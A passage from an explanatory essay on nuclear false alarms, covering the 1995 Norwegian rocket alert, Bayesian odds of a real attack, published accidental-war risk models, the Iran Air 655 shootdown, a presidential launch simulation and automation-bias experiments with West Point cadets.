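Yeltsin said that he had immediately contacted the defense minister and the generals and that they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He cannot have followed it from the beginning, since the alarm took time to reach him. He also had a political reason to tell the story, because Russian troops were doing badly in Chechnya. He suggested that someone might have been testing Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. The newspaper *Kommersant* wrote at the time that the rocket had given him a convenient way to remind the West of his nuclear weapons.

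Podvig has become more doubtful that the alarm reached Yeltsin. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), he wrote that it seemed to have gone "all the way up the chain of command". Fifteen years later, he told Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin and had probably stopped at the command center of the early-warning army. He found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

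Dvorkin's account is evidence against this theory. He insisted that the incident posed no danger, so he had good reason to say that the alarm had stopped before reaching Yeltsin, but he told Frontline that the information "was passed on to the President". Habiger also believed that the call had gone through. Yeltsin probably heard about the rocket that morning, though this does not establish that he considered firing anything.

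A second scare, caused by a press report, has confused the story further. At 4:15 that afternoon, a Russian military source told the news agency Interfax that Russian forces had shot down an incoming missile, although the Russian military had known for hours where the rocket had come down. The report briefly moved currency markets, and Interfax corrected it about 50 minutes later. McKevitt (2026), in *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*, treats the two events as one, which makes it seem that the world was close to nuclear war for about an hour.

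### What the satellites could rule out

More time would have helped Russian leaders less than one might expect. Further tracking could show more exactly where the rocket would land, but a missile meant to blind the radars did not have to land in Russia. The leaders could rule out such an attack only after the rocket had passed overhead without exploding, and they could not safely wait for that because a submarine missile could hit Moscow in perhaps ten minutes.

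Looking for other missiles was more useful. Blinding the radars makes sense only if many more missiles are following, and the Oko satellites watched the American missile fields around the clock in 1995. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, concludes that Yeltsin's display "must have shown" that no massive attack was on its way. Nobody has published what the display showed, so this is an inference from the satellites' coverage, though a strong one.

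Seeing no launches is evidence against an attack only if the sensor would have detected them. The radars could not have detected launches when Petrov had to decide, but in 1995 the satellites had a clear view of the places from which a main attack would be expected. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were easier to dismiss for the same reason.

But the satellites could not rule out a submarine attack. Oko could not detect one, and Russia's few newer satellites did not cover all of the oceans. Russia had no radar or satellite coverage of one corridor from the Pacific, through which Trident missiles could have hit Moscow without warning. Forden and colleagues suggest this gap may explain why the leaders kept watching the rocket for so long after the satellites had shown no ICBM launches.

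A few years later the same rocket would have been harder to dismiss. Russia lost a radar station in Latvia that watched the Atlantic approach, and its satellites began to fail. By 2000 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. For at least seven hours a day, an empty display would not have ruled out a launch. If a similar rocket had gone up during a crisis around 2015, when Russia had only its radars, its leaders would have had one ambiguous track, perhaps ten minutes to decide, and no way to check whether ICBMs were following.

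Podvig doubted that these gaps made a mistaken launch more likely. The system declined gradually, so Russian officers knew its limits and had reason to distrust its alarms. He thought a loss of capability would be dangerous only if it came suddenly or if officers discovered it during an attack. He opposed American help with repairs because it might make the officers overconfident.

This argument applies better to a fault like the one in 1983 than to the 1995 launch. The Norwegian rocket was real, and distrusting the radar would not have helped anyone identify it. Podvig also accepts that launch on warning could become Russia's main option in a serious crisis, when an attack seemed more likely. Evidence about the American missile fields would matter most then.

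### Near-disaster or a system that worked

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called January 25 "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", arguing that no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a threat that seemed real. Blair saw a definite risk of a mistaken launch but could not say how large it was, and he thought the calm political situation had reduced it. He worried that Russia could no longer afford to keep many of its submarines at sea or its mobile missiles hidden in the forests, which left them as exposed as missiles in silos. Postol worried that people were on such high alert when there was no crisis.

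The Russian military thought the command system had stopped the alarm at the right moment. Dvorkin said that no president would launch on warning because of one missile, or even two or three. Habiger was also unconcerned because, by his account, the Russians had only activated a communications link. Ashton Carter, a Pentagon official at the time, thought the incident less dangerous than many people had inferred, and was more worried that a hungry or angry Russian might sell nuclear material. Podvig rated the danger "3 out of 10" because the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile and, as in his account of 1983, leaders would first wait for explosions on Russian soil.

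Dvorkin's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the fear was not about one missile alone. Podvig's is stronger, though it fits a blinding attack less well. The first explosions in such an attack would have been far above the ground, perhaps not over Russia, and would have destroyed the radar picture that leaders needed while they waited. Still, a launch that morning was very unlikely, because there was no explosion, the satellites showed no ICBMs, and the two countries were on good terms. Pry's claim depends almost entirely on the briefcase, which could not fire anything and which Yeltsin may have used only to make a phone call.

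It is harder to accept that the system worked as it should. An alarm about a science experiment reached the president, probably because the warning crews never received a letter that Norway had sent at least a month earlier. Five days after the alert, according to McKevitt, Russia called it "a misunderstanding" that must not happen again. Yet Dvorkin told Frontline that nobody had investigated it and that he saw no reason for anyone to do so.

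## How likely a false alarm is to end in a launch

Every warning of nuclear attack that American, Soviet or Russian officers are known to have received has been false. This is roughly what one should expect, because real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. It is much harder to estimate how often a false alarm might lead a government to fire, because none ever has.

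### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the odds that an attack is under way after a warning arrives:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this warning during a real attack, divided by the probability of getting it when there is no attack. For recurring alarms, one can compare how often attacks would set them off with how often other causes do.

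In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, or about 98 a year. Nobody knows how often to expect an attack, but suppose it is once in 1,000 years and that the sensors would never miss one. Officers would then hold about 98,000 of these conferences on false alarms for each one on a real attack. Four alarms in the same 18 months led to threat assessment conferences, and at that rate there would be about 2,700 false ones for each attack. An alarm that reaches this level is more likely to be real because officers have already dismissed most of the harmless events.

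The number of false alarms also changes. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists NORAD's yearly counts of conferences on possible threats, which rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold a conference. If the risk of attack stayed the same, each conference was about one-sixth as likely to concern a real attack, but officers had about six times as many chances to make a mistake.

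### What a crisis does to the odds

An alarm is more likely to be real when an attack was already more likely. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* quotes two very different estimates from participants in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. The table applies Bundy's figure and the lower end of Kennedy's range to a 30-day crisis, assuming false alarms as frequent as in 1979 and 1980.

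| Assumed chance of attack | Odds at a conference on a possible threat | Odds at a threat assessment conference |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | 1 to 980,000 | 1 to 27,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1 to 98,000 | 1 to 2,700 |
| Once in 100 years | 1 to 9,800 | 1 to 270 |
| 1 in 100 during the crisis | 1 to 800 | 1 to 22 |
| 1 in 3 during the crisis | 1 to 24 | 1.5 to 1 |

With Kennedy's figure, a threat assessment conference would more likely than not concern a real attack, while with Bundy's the chance would be about 4 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of a crisis, because Kennedy was talking about war in general, which need not begin with a missile attack on the United States. Nervous officers might also call more conferences, which would make each one weaker evidence of an attack. Still, two well-informed people could reason correctly about the same alarm and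 reach opposite conclusions.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a satellite reports an attack and officers check the radar. If the radar gives one ten-minute false alarm a year, the chance of a coincidental match is, as before, about 1 in 26,000. If the radar would also certainly detect a real attack, its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 26,000. In peacetime this raises them from 1:98,000 to about 1:4, so the alarm is still probably false even though both sensors indicate an attack. In a crisis with Bundy's odds, the same confirmation makes an attack about 97 percent likely.

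Marsh used similar reasoning to compare two policies, both of which mean firing before any warhead explodes. Under what Marsh called "launch on warning", the president would fire on every alarm from one type of sensor, and an accidental war could come within a year on average. Under "launch under attack", the president would wait until two types of sensor indicated an attack, and the average time to an accidental war would be at least 19,467 years.

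The second figure holds only if the two alarms are independent. If just one false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that affects both reports, a second report raises the odds by a factor of at most 100, bringing the peacetime odds to only about 1 to 980. If every false alarm came from such a fault, the second report would add nothing.

Simulated data can have this effect. In November 1979, a simulated attack from a NORAD test appeared at several command posts. Officers could dismiss it quickly because some sensor data bypassed NORAD's computers. But according to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which look for submarine-launched missiles, reported directly to all four main command posts. Data from the other sensors, including the northern radars that would confirm an ICBM attack, went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

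The Soviet Union had a similar failure in January 1978. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar site in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked, and ran its combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. Officers canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land.

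Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged its confidence that an attack was under way. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general assessment of whether an attack was likely. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence, so a crisis and one false alarm could together look like a confirmed attack. It is reasonable to consider the political situation, but not to give it as much weight as a sensor. Raising the estimated chance of attack from one in 1,000 years to Bundy's 1 percent in a month multiplies the odds by about 120, while a warning from an independent radar multiplies them by 26,000.

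An article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, describes a similar loop between two countries. One side raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm. The other notices and raises its own, and the first side takes this as evidence that the alarm was real.

### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov's remark that nobody starts a war with five missiles is about a likelihood ratio. Suppose that one American attack in 1,000 would begin with so few, while half of all false alarms would show a handful of missiles. A handful would then be 500 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. Even if Petrov had first thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely, the small number alone would have reduced the chance of an attack to about 0.2 percent.

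These numbers are invented, but they show which beliefs the argument depends on. Some Russians feared in 1995 that an attack would begin with a single missile meant to blind the radars. A planner who expected one attack in five to begin this way would get a ratio of only 1 to 2.5 from a lone missile.

Petrov's distrust of the system fits the same rule, since an alarm is weaker evidence if false alarms are common. Podvig adds another reason, that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year. This also fits the rule, because it concerns the odds of an attack before the warning.

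### How sure a leader would need to be

A leader also has to decide what probability of attack would justify firing. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. L_false is the harm done by launching when there is no attack, and L_wait is the extra harm done by waiting when there is one. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_false, and waiting has an expected loss of *p* × L_wait. Launching is the better choice only if

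*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_wait)

The threshold would be 50 percent if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 99 percent if a mistaken launch were 99 times as bad as the other mistake.

L_wait includes only what launching early would have saved, such as the use of missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. It is easy to overestimate L_wait by counting all the damage from being attacked, but the enemy warheads will arrive whatever the leader does. Suppose a mistaken launch has a loss of 100. For a country that would lose all its nuclear forces by waiting, L_wait might be 25, which puts the threshold at 80 percent. If submarines at sea could still retaliate, L_wait might be 1, which raises the threshold to 99 percent. If the surviving submarines could do everything the leader wanted, L_wait would be zero and no uncertain warning would justify firing.

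Mobile missiles have the same effect. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. He concludes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) similarly finds that, for present forces, being able to launch rapidly has "no appreciable benefits to national security".

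The argument that having the option to launch on warning deters attacks is about how likely an attack is before any warning arrives. Once a warning has arrived, deterrence has either failed or was never tested, so the argument supports having the option but doesn't support using it.

To reach a 99 percent threshold from peacetime odds of 1 to 98,000, a leader would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly ten million, far more than one radar confirmation can supply. With Bundy's crisis odds the required ratio falls to about 80,000, which is still more than one confirmation can supply. With Kennedy's it is about 2,400, and one confirmation from an independent radar would be enough.

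Leaders under pressure may not reason this way. Blair, again citing General Butler, argued that a president would need far more will to withhold a launch in a crisis than to authorize one. If so, the threshold is lower in practice.

### Speed against accuracy

For any given quality of evidence, a rule that makes leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm also makes them more likely to miss a real attack. Better evidence eases this trade-off, but it takes time to collect. In an *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their article, Barrett and colleagues estimate that an American president facing an ICBM attack would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide after a warning from one kind of sensor, and 15 after waiting for two. These times are longer than most published estimates. For a submarine attack, they fall to about three minutes with one kind of sensor and zero with two.

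Officers can also use the extra minutes to find out what caused an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that this takes a few minutes on average, most likely three and a half, but that some alarms take much longer. Under the distribution of times they use, about 6 percent of alarms would still be unexplained after ten minutes and 24 percent after five. Cutting the time from ten minutes to five would leave leaders with about four times as many unexplained alarms. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data to check this distribution.

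Waiting five minutes for a second sensor to confirm an ICBM attack seems worthwhile, especially for a country with submarines at sea. An attack from a nearby submarine leaves no time for that wait. Barrett and colleagues also assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. This is partly rational, since less evidence is needed when an attack is more likely, but clouds and faulty chips cause false alarms no less often in a crisis.

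### The published risk models

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, combined a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They found that leaders in a major crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to adopt it. Under that policy, they estimated, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

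Barrett and colleagues read the 1986 figure as the chance that leaders would face a serious unresolved alarm in such a crisis, so it does not mean that half of these crises would end in war. The figure does not cover what leaders would do next or how often such crises occur. Marsh had criticized earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that a country would automatically fire if it could not resolve a false alarm in time.

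Barrett and colleagues tried to include these missing steps by using a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break a disaster into the events that must happen first. For a mistaken launch, there must be a false alarm, officers must pass it up to the leaders, and the leaders must decide to fire. The researchers assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, and they multiplied that rate by the probabilities of the later steps. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times. For the yearly chance of an American-Russian crisis, for example, they used a range of zero to 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely.

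The table gives their estimates of the yearly probability that the United States or Russia fires in response to a false alarm.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Decision time strongly affected the results. Assuming that both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts lowered the first median from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

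The weakest input is the probability that leaders would fire once an alarm reached them. The authors had one case from calm periods, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and none from crises. They used a standard formula that gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without a launch, or one in three for calm periods and one in two for crises. It seems implausible that a leader would fire in response to a third of peacetime alarms, and the authors concede that the limits of their method are most obvious here. If the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, as Podvig believes, removing it would, oddly, raise the estimated chance of a launch in calm periods from a third to a half, because it is the only case counted as a leader holding back.

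The model also treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions, much of the estimated risk disappears. But the authors note that they left out many possible failures, which could make their total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the specific values.

Other estimates cover nuclear war from all causes. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered crises, accidents or misperceptions, and conventional wars, and put the expected probability of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age above 50 percent. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1 percent a year. Hellman, a Stanford engineer, also estimates about 1 percent a year, within a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He reasons that 10 percent a year seems too high after 66 years without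 a nuclear war, counting from 1955, and that 0.1 percent seems too low because it would require the world to survive about 15 crises like the one in 1962. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compares the risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent.

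These figures agree less than they appear to, because Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is almost as high as Hellman's estimate for all causes combined. Either false alarms account for nearly all the danger, which few specialists believe, or one of the estimates is wrong.

### What a record without a launch can prove

No country has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, but this record is only weak evidence that these models overstate the risk. When Barrett and colleagues tested their results against it, they found that 37 years without a launch, from 1975 to 2012, could rule out only average risks above 8 percent a year, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without a launch. The chance of 37 years without a launch is 47 percent if the true risk is 2 percent a year and 93 percent if it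 is 0.2 percent, so the record favors the lower figure by only about two to one.

Even this may be too reassuring, because a full nuclear war set off by a false alarm might have left nobody to study the statistics. People who can look back on the nuclear age will mostly find no such war in the record, whether the risk was high or low. The same problem affects the individual incidents. Officers corrected every known false alarm in time, which makes their methods look reliable, but if those methods had failed, there might be no one left to report it. The record is also incomplete because of secrecy. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

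Hellman replies that near misses also provide information about the risk. Each year is like a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but an observer can also notice whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge. The Concorde airliner had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tire ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before that, its tires had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have recognized the danger by studying how often these first two steps toward a crash occurred.

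This is a good reason to study false alarms that ended harmlessly, but the comparison with aircraft is less useful for the last step, the decision to launch. Engineers could use data from other aircraft to estimate the chance that a fuel leak would lead to a fire and a crash, but no comparable group of leaders has received a convincing false warning of nuclear attack. Other incidents are weak substitutes. During the 1962 crisis, according to a crew member, a Soviet submarine captain mistook practice depth charges for real ones, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer persuaded him to back down. Hellman thinks about 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, partly because one of the two officers wanted to use it.

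Podvig describes a contrary case from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centers. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the mistake. But the order was to raise readiness, not to fire, and it did not come with a report of incoming missiles.

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the book that contains Hellman's analysis, Scouras concludes that no single method can establish the likelihood of nuclear war. NORAD's counts give a fair idea of how often false alarms occurred, at least until 1983. The largest gap is in the evidence about people, because almost nothing in the record shows how often a leader with a few minutes to decide would believe a false alarm.

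## How well people judge in minutes: a shootdown and controlled experiments

Most evidence on how people would judge a nuclear warning in a few minutes has to come from other kinds of decisions. Naval officers sometimes have only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. On July 3, 1988, officers on the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* wrongly decided that Iran Air Flight 655 was hostile and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Researchers have also put volunteers under deadlines in simulations. In one, about two-thirds of those playing an American president chose to launch nuclear weapons.

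### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them on screens in the ship's combat information center. That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, and flew toward the ship along a civilian air route. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it.

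Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the two differed on nearly every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded | What key crew members believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit | Descending toward the ship |
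| Speed | Normal for an airliner in a climb | Increasing, as in an attack |
| Identification signal | A code of the kind civilian aircraft send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. The operator who checked identification signals had to set the equipment to a particular distance and direction. He apparently left it set on Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, and a military plane on the ground there could have answered. He also checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

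After someone called the aircraft an F-14 on the ship's internal voice circuit, others treated that as established. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But Rogers kept hearing about a fighter, and in the last minutes a crew member began calling out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude was rising. Fogarty attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members who expected an attack unconsciously changed the data to fit that expectation.

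The false altitudes may also have a more mundane explanation. Aegis had merged two tracks of the airliner, one from the *Vincennes* and one from a nearby ship, and kept only one of the two track numbers. It then reassigned the discarded number to a distant American plane that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have got that plane's altitude instead of the airliner's. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it off a small console, which did not show whether it was rising or falling.

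The crew had good reasons to expect trouble. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible Iranian attack around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend the ship.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. For much of that time he was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other sent loose equipment flying around the combat center. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he let the plane come closer while the crew broadcast warnings and got no answer. The crew sent many of these warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

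Aegis recorded the plane's altitude, speed and signal correctly, but the crew had to work out what the plane was. The inquiry therefore does not support the claim by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Rogers mostly heard the system's data through the crew, rather than weighing it against their reports and choosing the reports. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

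The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the plane was not a threat, partly because it was not using an attack radar and F-14s had no known ability to attack ships. Carlson had the same few minutes as Rogers, but no gunboats were attacking his ship and nobody was telling him that the plane was diving.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told. This view has some merit, because a captain has a stronger case than a president for firing on uncertain evidence. A ship that waits too long may sink with several hundred people aboard. If firing wrongly and waiting wrongly would kill about as many people, firing makes sense once an attack is more likely than not. The chance of an attack would have been well above that threshold for a diving F-14 and close to zero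 for a climbing airliner.

The Navy was investigating its own ship, and Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The Navy's findings about the data are more credible than this might suggest, because they contradicted the crew.

### Playing the president in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a simulation that puts one person in the role of president during a missile warning. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's codes. They ran it with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). They conducted one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt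 (2025) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*.

In *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, Borger (2021) described trying the simulation for *The Guardian*. It begins in the Oval Office, where a muted television shows Russian troop movements. A siren sounds, and an officer takes the president down a hidden elevator to the situation room. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A voice reports with "high confidence" that 299 Russian missiles are on their way, probably toward the ICBM silos, and that about two million Americans will die, while a Secret Service officer talks about evacuation by helicopter.

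A general on a screen points to a clock, which gives the president 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and warns that the country will lose all its ICBMs if the president has not decided by then. A silent aide lays out three options:

- **A limited strike** on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people.
- **A full-scale strike** on Russia's nuclear forces, killing 10 to 25 million.
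- **A strike that adds the Russian leadership and war industries**, killing 30 to 45 million.

Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. Nobody could be sure, and the adviser, who had joined the call by then, remembered that the warning network had recently repelled one. The simulation ends when the aide shows the launch codes, and participants never learn what happens next.

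Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast episode with Weiner, that two-thirds launched. The figures may differ partly because Kütt spoke before the trials had finished, and the two may also have counted some choices differently. Borger rejected all three options and ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed and confirmed the attack, so he chose to use nuclear weapons but did not launch on warning.

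The participants noticed that the evidence was poor. Weiner said they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to end the experience. Riles reports Weiner's view that people in such a crisis fall back on familiar language and habits, and protect military assets before human lives. The general encourages them to put military assets first by warning about the loss of missiles. Borger had trouble taking in the details over the siren, and needed a few minutes to realize that a president could order someone to turn it off.

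According to Princeton SGS (2025), Weiner has concluded that emotion and intuition play the largest part in these choices and that people may form their preferences on the spot. The interviews seem to support this. But the simulation can't show that the deadline caused people to launch unless a similar group faces the same warning without a time limit. It also never establishes whether the attack is real, so there is no correct answer. One can still judge the participants' reasoning. With submarines at sea, a president would need very strong evidence to justify firing, but these participants had one briefing and an unresolved question about hacking.

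The scenario is also close to the worst case, with a large attack, almost no warning and a general who pushes for a decision. Chambers and colleagues found that real exercises were moving away from this pattern by 2019. The disarmament group Global Zero helped to fund the project and design the simulation. The researchers did interview former officials, though, and Richard Burt, who had negotiated arms reductions with the Soviet Union, said that "you walk into that simulation and come out a changed person."

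### How the list of options changes the choice

None of the simulation's three options was to hold fire. Participants could choose not to launch, but they had to think of it themselves. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether this mattered. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the survey listed that option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner inferred that these people had wanted to hold fire all along but had lacked the presence of mind to ask for an unlisted option.

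The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes the same pattern, in which most people without the option pick some form of retaliation, even when they are deeply uneasy about it. The list of options may therefore have caused some of the launches in the simulation. If so, those launches are weaker evidence that people under a deadline want to fire, and they strengthen the case that whoever writes the options has a great deal of influence.

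Other surveys have found that an extra option can also make a strike more attractive. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Daniel Post, who once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, built on a 2017 study in which Americans considered bombing Iran to save 20,000 American troops. In that study, about 56 percent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 percent approved of one that would kill two million. Slovic, Post and their colleagues offered both strikes together, along with the choice not to strike. More people then chose the smaller strike, including many who would have refused it on its own. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, in which a worse option makes a similar one look better.

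The options in the presidential simulation follow the same pattern, with a strike that kills 5 million people next to one that kills 45 million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, also raises the concern that biases seen in supermarket shoppers may affect leaders. But respondents in the Iran surveys were considering using nuclear weapons first, and they could take their time. The surveys show that people's preferences about nuclear weapons are easy to shift even without time pressure, but not how much more a deadline would shift them.

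### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to follow a machine's bad advice. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Psychologists demonstrated automation bias long before the current generation of AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a missile warning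 system may therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that users of automated warning systems might surrender their judgment in a crisis, but there was then almost no evidence about how soldiers would behave.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether they were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds, the cadets did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers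 decided at random whether the advice was right.

They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries, including the United States. The results below come from the five easier rounds, in which all three features were at least partly visible and participants could have checked the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
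|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of making this error when the algorithm was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting the algorithm's correct advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm's advice. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the estimated chances do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public). The estimates adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. They are about twice the raw shares because they cover only trials with wrong advice, roughly half of the total.

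The adjustment for skill matters because the public did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and taking advice when one is guessing isn't obviously a bias. The comparison may even understate the difference between the groups. If the cadets were also right more often in the main rounds, they had more correct answers that the algorithm's advice could lead them to change.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an algorithm, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If the algorithm was right in half of these trials, an aversion rate of 44.4 percent of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. That is implausible for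 a group that got 77 percent right in practice. The count probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was not (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Neither description affected the public much. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but the label didn't indicate accuracy in this experiment, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. Similarly, Petrov's console in 1983 gave its top reliability rating to a false alarm.

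It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all of them about AI and about making decisions in combat, but it also selects its students, and these cadets had volunteered. Chatbots also became common between the survey of the public in 2022 and the survey of the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. In the adjusted comparison, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would make the error, so lessons about AI are less likely to be the main reason.

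### What the experiments leave out

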